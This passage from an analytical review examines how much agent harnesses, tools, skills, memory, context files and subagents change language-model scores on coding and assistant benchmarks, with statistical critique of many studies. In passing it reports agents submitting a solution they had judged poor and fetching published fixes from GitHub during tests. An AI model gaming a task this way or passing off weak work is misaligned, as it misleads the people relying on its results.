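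Most of the rise from 5% to nearly 40% that Aschenbrenner cited came from OpenAI's post-training, which raised the simplest GPT-4 agent's score to 30%. METR gained about as much by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its most elaborate harness. METR's own improvements added the other 8 points. If GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, the figure Davidson and colleagues used, those 8 points would equal roughly a doubling of training compute. But the 8-point difference was not statistically significant, so there may have been no gain at all.

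METR thought substantial room for improvement remained. It could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, and it left several obvious techniques untried. It had also designed its improvements for GPT-4 and largely reused them for GPT-3.5, so it may have overestimated the gap between the two models and understated its own gains relative to that gap. But two popular open-source harnesses did worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so making a harness more complex could easily worsen its performance.

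The gain is much larger on software benchmarks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares the best agent on SWE-bench at each date with the strongest model in a minimal harness. In late 2024, the better harnesses raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, a new model in the minimal harness did not match the previous generation's best agent, so a good harness was worth more than a generation of models. METR's improvements were worth about a third of a generation.

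The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. METR held back its test tasks while it developed its agents. SWE-bench was public, and many teams competed to build harnesses for it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) points out that the best of these harnesses often had knowledge of the benchmark built in, such as separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again. The paper's own simple harness solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the best public harness solved 62.2% with the same model.

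Pimpale and colleagues could not convert this gap into training compute because developers no longer published the figures for most leading models, so they used release dates instead. They fitted one trend to scores from their simple harness and a second to data that included the best public scores, then extended both into the future. The projected scores for January 2026 were 54% and 87%. The second trend reached 90% in March 2026, nearly two years before the first. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the corresponding gap was only six months, probably because far fewer people had worked on harnesses for it.

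The lower forecast was too pessimistic, because mini-SWE-agent scored 74% with Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025, and beat even the elaborate harness of a year earlier. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this might happen, since they had fitted their trends almost entirely to models that predated reasoning training. AISI also saw the gap closing in its latest tests, but could not tell whether harnesses mattered less, the benchmark was running out of hard problems, or harness builders needed time to catch up with new models. Hu and colleagues found that the gap also narrowed between one Claude model and its successor, so a gain measured on one model is a poor guide to the gain on the next.

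In *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues measured harness gains by price instead of training compute. They took results for 18 models from a public leaderboard that records accuracy and cost, and compared a general-purpose harness with others, most of them designed for particular benchmarks. In the best cases, changing the harness cut the price of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. By their estimate, the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a reduction of that size would equal two years of progress in models.

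Most changes of harness had far smaller effects, and some reduced performance. On GAIA, a test of everyday assistant tasks, one specialised harness helped some models and hurt others, and any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping the same order. A larger training run rarely has such uneven effects, so it is doubtful that a single multiplier could describe a harness's value. The specialised harnesses may also be too closely fitted to their benchmarks to help elsewhere. The data cover too little time to show whether harnesses are improving, so the trend that Eli and Joel tried to forecast is still unknown.

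## Experiments that change the harness and keep the model

A direct way to measure what a harness adds is to run one model in two harnesses on the same tasks. Researchers published many such comparisons in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. In some, an elaborate commercial product does no better than a loop of about a hundred lines of code. In others, a model's score drops by nearly half when researchers switch it from one well-known harness to another.

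Nearly all of these experiments compare working harnesses with one another. Each harness already lets the model run commands or search the web, so the results provide evidence about the elicitation gap but almost none about the tool gap.

### Commercial products against simple loops

METR publishes estimates of models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Some readers suspected that the estimates were too low, because METR mostly used its own plain harnesses while Anthropic and OpenAI had put far more engineering into theirs. To test this, METR ran two comparisons in February. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in a ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, a more elaborate METR harness. Before each action, Triframe has one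 subagent suggest a strategy, several propose actions and others rate the proposals.

METR tested the differences with a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the results and recalculates the time horizon for each. Claude Code beat the ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples, close to the 50% expected if the two were equal. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but the difference was not statistically significant.

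A shortage of tokens does not seem to explain the result for Claude Code, since quadrupling its budget to 32 million tokens barely changed the time horizon. The lack of a user may matter more. People usually check on Claude Code and Codex while the agents work, but nobody did so on METR's tasks. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, though no user was there to reply. At the last step of its plan, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once found that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. METR also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a variant that may suit the Codex harness better. The researcher doubted that the variant would more than double the time horizon, which still leaves room for a large gain.

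A newer model gave much the same result. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran Claude Opus 5.5 on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode, an open-source coding harness.

Further engineering work on a harness does not always raise its scores. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested 35 releases of Qwen Code, a coding harness from Alibaba whose developers put out about ten releases a week. They ran each release twice on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B, throughout. The share of tasks solved ranged between 23% and 39% with no significant trend, and one of the earliest releases scored highest. Average token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the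 latest ones.

The extra tokens came mostly from longer runs. The newer releases took 18% more turns, and the harness resends the whole history at every turn. Their opening instructions and tool descriptions were also about 8% longer. One release used 52% more tokens than the previous day's release and solved the same share of tasks. It had passed all the project's automated checks, which test whether the software runs, not how well the agent works.

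Much of the spread in scores between releases could be noise, including the early peak. Ben Sghaier and colleagues treat the changes as real because the two runs of a release agreed on 87.7% of tasks. But with disagreement on the other 12.3%, chance alone gives the average of two 50-task runs a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The best and worst of 35 identical releases would then typically differ by about 10 points, compared with the 16 observed.

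The flat trend is better supported, but it concerns one harness and one fairly weak model. A limit of ten minutes per task may also have penalised any release that made the agent more thorough. Some of the largest changes, including one that added translations of the interface, had nothing to do with repairing code.

### How much changes when nothing changes

Liu and Han designed their study around this problem. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then repeated runs of every model with nothing changed. On the 45 hard tasks, changing the harness typically altered the outcome of 13% of the tasks, from pass to fail or the reverse, and so did rerunning the same setup. Changing the model altered 26%.

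No harness led consistently across the seven models. Four of the models also attempted 445 other tasks from the same benchmark, most of them easier. On these tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2), even though Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends 800.

A single run can give a misleading result, even with 445 tasks. When Liu and Han first tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the best and worst of the three harnesses differed by only 0.2 points. When they repeated the test, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a difference that would have been statistically significant on its own.

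Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would miss a real difference of 13 points about half the time, while a test with 445 tasks would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. Many published comparisons are small. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compares two models in three open-source harnesses, with one attempt at each of 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in a harness called Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. The 95% interval for that 8-point gap runs from zero to 18 points, so the study is compatible with a large harness effect or with none.

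Liu and Han also cut their agents off from the internet because, in early runs with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts fetched the published fix from GitHub. Other comparisons that use public tasks and allow web access may partly measure how easily each harness lets the agent find the answer.

### The average effect

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, made the largest comparison. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times each, at a cost of more than $300,000. They ran every model in both its native harness and Terminus-2, which works with any model.

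The researchers fitted a statistical model that gives each benchmark its own baseline and estimates a separate effect for each AI model and each harness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated effects of the best and worst AI models differed by 0.451, which is 5.2 times the difference of 0.087 between the best and worst harnesses.

That ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses were tested. The models ranged from the small, cheap GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, while all four harnesses were competent products. Testing only frontier models would have made the range between models much narrower, and including a badly made harness would have widened the range between harnesses. A difference of 0.087 is also not negligible, since it amounts to almost nine points averaged over 54 benchmarks. Liu and Han cite another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, on which scores spanned 4.9 points across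 five harnesses and 16.8 points across twelve models.

To study why agents fail, Shi and colleagues also had two people label 200 failed runs by cause. An AI judge calibrated on those labels then classified the causes of 6,028 failures by three frontier models on hard tasks. Wrong facts, faulty algorithms and edits that broke hidden tests were the main causes in both the native harness and Terminus-2. This supports Panickssery's view that models mostly fail because they lack raw ability, though the judge agreed only moderately well with the human labels.

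The harness still affected how agents worked. Claude Code and Codex let an agent go back and correct itself, while Terminus-2 makes it plan, execute and finish in a fixed order. GPT-5.4 gave up on difficult tasks more often in Terminus-2 than in Codex.

Some of the failures came from broken tasks. Human reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidate tasks for this reason. One task failed any solution whose log messages did not use particular wording, which the instructions never mentioned. Tasks like this lower the score in every harness and hide any differences between them.

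### Large gaps in particular pairings

An average effect can be small because large effects in opposite directions cancel out. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. It paired five models with four harnesses on three benchmarks, and also tested Claude Code and Codex with their own makers' models. The widest gap was on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 63.

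| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Native harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 | 31 (Claude Code) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 | 35 (Codex) |

In OpenHands, Claude solved 57% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 49%. In PI, a minimal harness with four tools, Claude solved 30% and GPT-6 Astra solved 60%. Li and colleagues conclude that changing the harness reverses the models' ranking.

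An estimate of the sampling error supports only part of that conclusion. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n tasks, the standard error of the difference is √[p₁(1−p₁)/n + p₂(1−p₂)/n]. Claude succeeded on 36 tasks in OpenHands and 31 in Claude Code, which are rates of 0.571 and 0.492. The difference is 7.9 points, with a standard error of 8.9 points. The 95% interval runs from about −9 to +25 points, so we can't tell from these data which harness is better.

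The formula treats the two sets of results as independent, although both come from the same tasks. Pairing the results by task usually gives a more sensitive test, but it probably wouldn't show a significant difference here. If the two runs disagreed on only nine tasks, about the rate Liu and Han found for reruns, OpenHands would have solved seven of them and Claude Code two. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance 18% of the time.

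OpenHands had 36 successes and PI had 19, a difference of 27.0 points with a standard error of 8.5 and a confidence interval of about 10 to 44. Chance would produce a gap this large roughly once in 650 comparisons. This gap is weaker evidence than that figure suggests, because it is the largest of 30 among the four general harnesses on this benchmark, but it is still unlikely to be due to chance alone.

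The same arithmetic applies to the supposed reversal. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude in PI, 38 tasks to 19, is well outside the noise. But Claude's lead in OpenHands, 36 to 31, could be due to chance, and so could GPT-6 Astra's rise from 31 in OpenHands to 38 in PI. The table is therefore good evidence that PI suits Claude badly, but weak evidence that Claude is better than GPT-6 Astra in any harness.

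Li and colleagues did not isolate the cause of Claude's drop, but they read many runs closely, and the failures they found were mundane. PI sets no default time limit on commands, and in 34 runs on two of the benchmarks, the agent's last command never returned and the run stalled. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in PI, which may be why it works well with such a minimal harness.

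In one case, the model Kimi K3 wrote a script that left the image editor GIMP waiting for input. In the PI harness, the script hung until the 40-minute deadline and the task failed. In the openJiuwen harness, the same mistake hit a 300-second limit. The harness reported the timeout, Kimi identified the problem, and the whole task took 11 minutes.

OpenHands had a different weakness. It stops an agent that keeps repeating a failing action, and this rule ended 55 runs. In 48 of them, Kimi had repeatedly left out the same required part of an edit request. Kimi avoided this error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

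The best-documented pairing effect in Liu and Han's study also seems to have an ordinary cause. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger task set. When a response hit the maximum length, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended that way, and all but one failed. Raising the limit increased OpenCode's successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146, just short of a statistically significant change.

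OpenCode performed well with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, leading mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than two points apart.

A native harness doesn't guarantee a good fit either. In the Nanyang study, Claude got its best score with Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks, but GPT-6 Astra never got its best score with Codex. Most of these margins are too small to trust, but a big advantage from training a model with its own harness should have been easier to see.

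The largest score gaps in the literature probably reflect harnesses that are poorly connected more than ones that are poorly designed. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% on a coding benchmark with a minimal adapter (the code that links it to the test) and 73.4% with a full one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites differences of up to nearly 48 points for the same model on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents. Gaps like these matter to anyone who reads a leaderboard or builds a harness from scratch, but a firm that already uses a competent product cannot expect as large a gain from switching to another.

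### Harder questions and stronger models

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found gaps of up to 28 points between working harnesses. GAIA's questions require an assistant to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. Starace registered the predictions and methods in advance, then ran five models in three harnesses, with three attempts at each of 139 questions from the two easier of GAIA's three levels.

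One harness was a standard ReAct loop. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor that used the tools and a rater that accepted the answer or sent it back. The last had the model write a full plan without tools and then carry it out in a fresh context. The table shows accuracy on Level 2, the harder level used, and excludes attempts affected by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models.

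| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor, rater | Plan, then execute | Largest gap, in points | Gap between the two planning harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 | 4 |

The 28-point figure for Opus comes from a comparison that changes the tools as well as the loop. The ReAct loop had a web browser, while the two planning harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. Opus's scores differed by about one point between the two planning harnesses, which had identical tools.

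The gap also depends on how the faulty attempts are counted. If they count as failures, it shrinks from 28 points to 14. The fault tended to occur after the harness had dropped older material from the context, which happens in long runs, so the missing attempts were probably harder than average. The true gap for these two set-ups is probably between 14 and 28 points.

Starace also switched off every model's reasoning mode to control costs. A harness that forces a model to plan may have supplied some of the thinking that the model would otherwise have done on its own. With reasoning on, the gaps might be smaller.

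One registered prediction was that stronger models would depend less on the harness. The Claude models fit this prediction on the easier questions, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but on the harder questions Opus had the largest gap. A statistical test confirmed that the harness mattered more for some models than for others, but not in the predicted direction. Starace concluded that nobody can count on the elicitation gap to shrink as models improve.

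That conclusion relies on the ReAct results, which involved different tools. On the harder questions, the gap between the two planning harnesses was 26 points for Haiku, 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, a pattern that matches Starace's original prediction. Gemini's 11-point gap fit less well. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tested ten models with seven harnesses, the link between a model's strength and its sensitivity to the harness also depended on how the researchers scored the tasks.

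The kind of task probably explains some of the difference between the GAIA results and those of the coding studies. With the one model they tested, Liu and Han could rule out differences of more than two points between any two of their harnesses on spreadsheet tasks. Code and spreadsheets are stored in files that the agent can reopen at any time. A harness has more influence when the material does not fit in the context window.

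Some tasks in Wang and colleagues' medical study required an agent to find a fact in a patient history spread over 70 to 100 conversations. Gemma 4, a small open-weight model from Google, answered 49% of these questions correctly in one harness and 77% in another, Codex. Changing the harness made little difference when the work was too hard for the model. On clinical data workflows, such as screening patients for trials, Gemma 4 solved about 1% of the tasks in either harness.

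Across all the models and tasks that Wang and colleagues tested, the harness and its fit with particular models accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. The harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent produced an answer at all than in how good the answers were. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also separated completion from quality, on six benchmarks, and found that the harness with the best task scores was not always the one in which a model most reliably finished its runs.

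In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents between 2 and 12 hours to improve AI research software. Moving GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code from Claude Code to their native harnesses made results steadier from run to run but hardly changed the best result out of three. Steadier results help a company because it cannot always pay for three attempts and may have no verifier to pick the best one.

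### Differences in cost

Harnesses that solve the same number of tasks can use very different numbers of tokens. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, with both models. OpenCode took only about 1.2 times as many turns, so extra turns were not the reason.

The true ratio is probably much smaller, because Goose reports only a single total, which very likely leaves out most of the text it sends repeatedly. Goose's total for Qwen averages roughly 750 tokens per turn. Mini-SWE-agent, which is about as light as harnesses get, sends more than that with every call in standing instructions and tool descriptions alone (800 tokens).

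Liu and Han counted tokens more carefully and priced them at each vendor's rates. The most expensive of the three harnesses cost 8% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, and there was no detectable difference in the number of tasks solved.

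Which harness was cheapest also depended on the model. Mini-SWE-agent sends the least text per step, but it used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash because the model took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code. In the Nanyang study, GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of the Terminal-Bench tasks in PI at $4.66 per task, and 52% in DeepSeek's harness at $19.94.

Savings this large are also a form of unused capability, because a user who pays a quarter as much per attempt can make four attempts for the same money, or give the agent work that was not worth automating at the old price.

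### The step that these experiments leave out

Mini-SWE-agent's single tool, the command line, lets a model read any file, run any test and write any program it needs. When Claude Code only matches mini-SWE-agent, the most likely reason is that a strong model with a command line already has most of what these tasks require. The result does not suggest that the model could do them without any tools.

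None of the comparisons here includes a model without tools, which would score close to zero on most of these benchmarks. Adding a working harness to such a model raises its score by far more than the difference between any two products.

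## What tools, context, memory and subagents each contribute

Researchers use ablations to find out which parts of a harness matter, because comparing whole harnesses does not show this. In an ablation, they remove one part, keep everything else the same and measure how much the score changes. They can also start from a minimal harness and add one part at a time. The two methods can give different results. If two parts do the same useful job, removing either one barely lowers the score, but adding either one to a minimal harness raises it noticeably.

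Hu and colleagues used the second method. They started from mini-SWE-agent and tested each addition with two Chinese models on the 200 tasks of ProgramBench. In each task, the agent can run a finished program and must write its own version from scratch, which a set of tests then checks. With mini-SWE-agent alone, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.88 out of 100 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.14.

| Part added | Qwen, change in points | DeepSeek, change in points | Change in input tokens (Qwen, DeepSeek) |
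|---|---|---|---|
| File tools | +4.57 | +3.54 | +8%, +19% |
| To-do list | Small gain | Small gain | +21%, +4% |
| Skills (instructions loaded on demand) | Small gain | Larger gain than Qwen's | +13%, +3% |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 | −54%, −77% |
| General subagents | Loss | Loss | +10%, +52% |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 | +7%, −10% |
| All parts together | +7.37 | +6.21 | +16%, +7% |

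### Better-directed exploration

The file tools let the model read part of a file, write a file, edit a passage or find files by name. Mini-SWE-agent's command line already allows all these operations, so the gain comes from making them easier.

The task-specific subagents had narrower jobs. One studied how the original program behaves, another compared the copy's output with the original's, and a third reviewed the finished work. The general subagents followed the stages of ordinary software development, such as requirements, architecture and coding. They increased tool calls by 51% for Qwen and 83% for DeepSeek but lowered the scores.

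Hu and colleagues read the failed runs and found two opposite mistakes. Some agents kept testing small details of the original program, missed its main functions and ran out of steps. Others tried it a few times, assumed they understood it and started writing.

One task was to rebuild jq, a command-line tool for processing data. In mini-SWE-agent, the agent probed the original 133 times, and its copy passed 1,602 of 6,491 tests (24.68%). With all the parts added, it used 43 probes and passed 4,425 tests (68.17%). On calcurse, a calendar program, the number of probes instead rose from 3 to 45, and the share of tests passed rose from 61.74% to 75.18%. These two cases are hand-picked, but the better harness also produced fewer extreme probe counts across all of Qwen's runs.

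The specialised subagents include advice specific to this kind of task, such as comparing a copy with the original, which other tasks may not have. Pimpale and colleagues raised the same concern about harnesses built for SWE-bench. A firm that gives its agents varied work would need different subagents for each kind. Hu and colleagues also give only one score per version, without a confidence interval, so the main reason to trust the direction of each effect is that the two models agree.

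For Qwen, the separate gains from file tools and specialised subagents add up to 10.48 points, more than the 7.37 it gained from the full set. The full set also included the two parts that lowered scores on their own. Nobody tested it without them, so a better combination may exist. The full set still came within about two points of Claude Code and OpenCode.

### What compression removed

Hu and colleagues attribute the loss from context compression to missing detail, because rebuilding a program requires the agent to remember many exact requirements. The harness moved long outputs into files and left only short previews in the context, which probably contributed more to the loss than summaries did. Without compression, the average input per step was about 38,000 tokens for Qwen and 71,000 for DeepSeek, far below the 350,000-token budget beyond which the harness would ask the model for a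 summary.

Agents with compression also stopped much sooner, after 62 steps instead of 104 for Qwen and 54 instead of 142 for DeepSeek. Most of the reduction in tokens came from these shorter runs. The agents may have stopped early because they forgot a requirement and thought they had finished, but the experiment cannot confirm this. The result is evidence against only this version of compression.

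### Instruction files

Programmers can give an agent background on a project in a file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start. More than 60,000 public projects have one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four pairings of agent and model with and without these files. On 138 tasks from 12 projects, files written by the developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Files written by the models lowered it by 2 points on the same tasks and by 0.5 points on 300 SWE-bench tasks. Those drops could also be chance, but the model-written files raised costs by 20% to 23%.

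The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned the package manager uv, they used it an average of 1.6 times per task, and otherwise almost never. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the extra cost. But the project overviews that most of the files included did not help them reach the relevant code sooner, presumably because an agent with a command line can find the code on its own.

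*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found a similar result with newer models. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of attempts without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex's rate fell from 58.8% to 56.9%. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the test would have missed even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time, so these rates are weak evidence about whether context files help.

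In one near miss, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired but instead wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, it knew the rule it had to enforce but connected the check incorrectly. Khatri concludes that such agents lacked implementation skill, which a file of project conventions cannot supply.

A file did seem to help when it contained a fact that takes a long time to discover. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude ran the whole suite less often and finished about 24% sooner, though this was measured on only five tasks.

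### Skills

A skill is a folder of instructions for one type of job, sometimes with scripts or reference material. The harness shows the model a short description, and the model loads the rest if it seems relevant.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found large gains from skills that people had written and selected. Across 87 tasks and 18 pairings of model and harness, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every pairing improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. Short and medium-length skills added about 20 points, while comprehensive documentation added 0.7.

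Two features of the test favour skills. Li and colleagues discarded tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The skills for the remaining tasks also fit those tasks very closely, as Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*. For a task about finding days with floods, the skills supplied the right data service, the address of the official flood thresholds and code for counting the days. Li and colleagues had screened out skills that leaked answers, so the two teams disagree about how much a skill can supply before it amounts to a solution.

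Liu and colleagues reran 84 of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 under conditions closer to ordinary use.

| Skills available to the agent | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Selected skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| Selected skills, which the agent may load or ignore | 51.2% |
| The same, mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| A search over 34,000 public skills plus the selected ones | 40.1% |
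| A search over the 34,000 public skills only | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

Even when the selected skills were available, Claude loaded all of them in only 49% of runs. Two weaker models did slightly worse with skills they found in the public collection than with no skills. Results improved when the agent searched for skills and then rewrote them for the task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has no purpose-made skills, this raised Claude's pass rate from 57.7% to 65.5%.

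Public skills helped even less in software engineering. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 skills in 3,920 paired runs, and the average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills helped significantly and two did harm. This is weak evidence that most of the six had a real effect, because testing 98 useless skills at the 5% level would produce about five significant results by chance.

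The two largest effects are probably real, since each went in the same direction in all four pairings of model and harness. A skill for a configuration library called Viper added 17.7 points. Without it, half the runs wrote a fragile substitute instead of using the library. A skill on asynchronous programming lowered the score by 17.0 points. Another skill did harm because its template put some new files in a different folder from the one the task named. The agent copied the template and passed 2 of 16 checks, compared with all 16 without the skill.

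Agents do badly when they write their own skills just before a task. In the three pairings that Li and colleagues tested, scores fell 8 to 12 points below those with no skills. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test of investment tasks, suggests two causes, the effort spent writing the skills and the use of unchecked instructions. Skills seem to help more when they have been checked. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), skills drawn from a stronger model's verified runs produced significant gains in four of eight set-ups on a banking test. In *Skill∞* (2026), GPT-6 Luna scored 60.7% on SkillsBench tasks with skills that an automatic method had tested and revised, 56.4% with human-selected skills and 45.5% with no skills.

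### Long-term memory

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (2025) divides long-term memory into general facts, procedures and past events. Skills are a kind of procedural memory. Most tests of memory systems ask questions about long conversations, and cover facts and past events rather than procedures.

An alternative to a memory system is to put the whole history in the context. On LongMemEval, a standard memory test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 66.6% with the full history. With the same model, the best memory system in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) scored 65.6%, and the next best scored 59.4%. *MemMachine* (2026) argues that memory systems do better, citing results on conversations of 16,000 to 26,000 tokens in which they beat the full history. It attributes this to models overlooking material in the middle of a long context, whereas a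 memory system picks out the relevant parts. Both papers present memory systems of their own, so neither comparison is neutral. Memory is most clearly needed when the history is too long for the context window.

An agent can find the right fact and still not use it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports that in 9,940 test runs with GPT-4.1 mini, agents failed to act on a correct fact already in their context about half the time (45% to 53%, depending on the memory system). Stronger models may do better, since this one is small and old. Memory can also do harm when a stored fact is out of date, a risk that earlier benchmarks did not measure under controlled conditions.

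Lessons from earlier tasks can help an agent with later ones. *SkillOS* (2026) trained a model to curate such lessons for an agent performing simulated household chores. The agent succeeded on 61.2% of tasks, compared with 55.7% using the strongest earlier memory method. The gains were generally larger on tasks with many steps than on single reasoning questions, perhaps because the same procedures recur. But *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) notes that few tests directly measure the quality of agents' memory. None of these results gives a figure for memory in a working coding agent that could be compared with the figures for tools and subagents.

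### One agent or several at equal cost

A team of agents usually uses more tokens than one agent, so a fair comparison gives both the same number. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations with matched compute. Relative to a single agent, team performance ranged from 80.8% better on financial analysis, where a coordinator could hand out separate parts of the problem, to 70.0% worse on planning tasks, where every step depends on the one before. Teams also did worse on work that required many tools, because each member had too few tokens left to use them well.

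Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The evidence for this rule is shaky. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, note that the statistical effect behind it is not significant under a stricter correction, and that one of its checks used only 20 tasks per case.

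They tested it on simulated customer service, using a team made up of a coordinator, an agent that operated the database and an agent that advised on company policy. The team scored 28 points lower than a single agent on average (95% interval 12 to 44), and did worse in both cases where the rule predicted it would do better. Without a budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and used 5.5 times as many tokens. The size of the loss was partly due to poor design, since the coordinator never saw descriptions of the tools it was giving instructions about.

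*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for such losses. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the message that one team member writes from C for the next. Then I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;C), where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The message can lose information about the answer but cannot add any, so an ideal reader of C does at least as well as an ideal reader of M.

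Real models, unlike ideal readers, miss things in long or cluttered contexts, and a short message may be easier for them to use than its source. The inequality also doesn't account for reasoning, which can make an answer easier to see without adding information. Tran and Kiela therefore expect teams to catch up when a single agent uses its context badly. In their experiments on questions that combine several facts, a single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except 100 thinking tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. *PACE* (2026) lists several other equal-budget comparisons in which debating agents did no better than a simple vote among independent answers.

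The specialised subagents on ProgramBench, which may seem to contradict this, differed from most of these teams in that the main agent kept control, every subagent worked on the same files, and each handled a job it could finish and report on. They changed input tokens by only +7% and −10% but raised output tokens by 54% and 30%, so extra spending explains at most part of the gain. Equal-budget tests also don't show what happens when money matters little, as with the very large teams of agents now working on mathematics.

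### Whether missing context is the main restraint

Aschenbrenner's onboarding problem does little to explain why today's agents fail at work on public code. The agent can read the whole project, and giving it a file of background information hardly changes its success rate. The near misses that Khatri examined came from faulty design and coding. The compression result suggests that losing details of the task itself hurts performance, but better onboarding would not prevent that.

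The account fits specialised work better. In tests by Li and colleagues, skills added 28.8 points in natural science and 11.6 in software engineering, probably because models see fewer specialist procedures in training. Those gains came from short, accurate instructions, so connecting an agent to a company's entire archive may help much less. The experts who wrote the instructions also deserve part of the credit, as Panickssery argued about perfect prompts. The models could not write equally useful instructions when asked, so it is hard to count the whole gain as capability they already had.

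None of these experiments covers knowledge that exists only in a firm's emails or its employees' heads. A public software project records most of what a programmer needs to know, but many workplaces do not keep such records, so missing context could still be the main constraint there.

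## Whether better models need the harness less

A strong model may find the right file or recover from an error without special help from its harness. If so, harness gains should shrink with every release, and a firm could wait for better models instead of engineering a harness. Hu and colleagues tested this before they studied separate components, starting with the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, which lists results for the same Claude models in several harnesses. The table gives mini-SWE-agent's score and the points that more elaborate harnesses added.

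| Set-up | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
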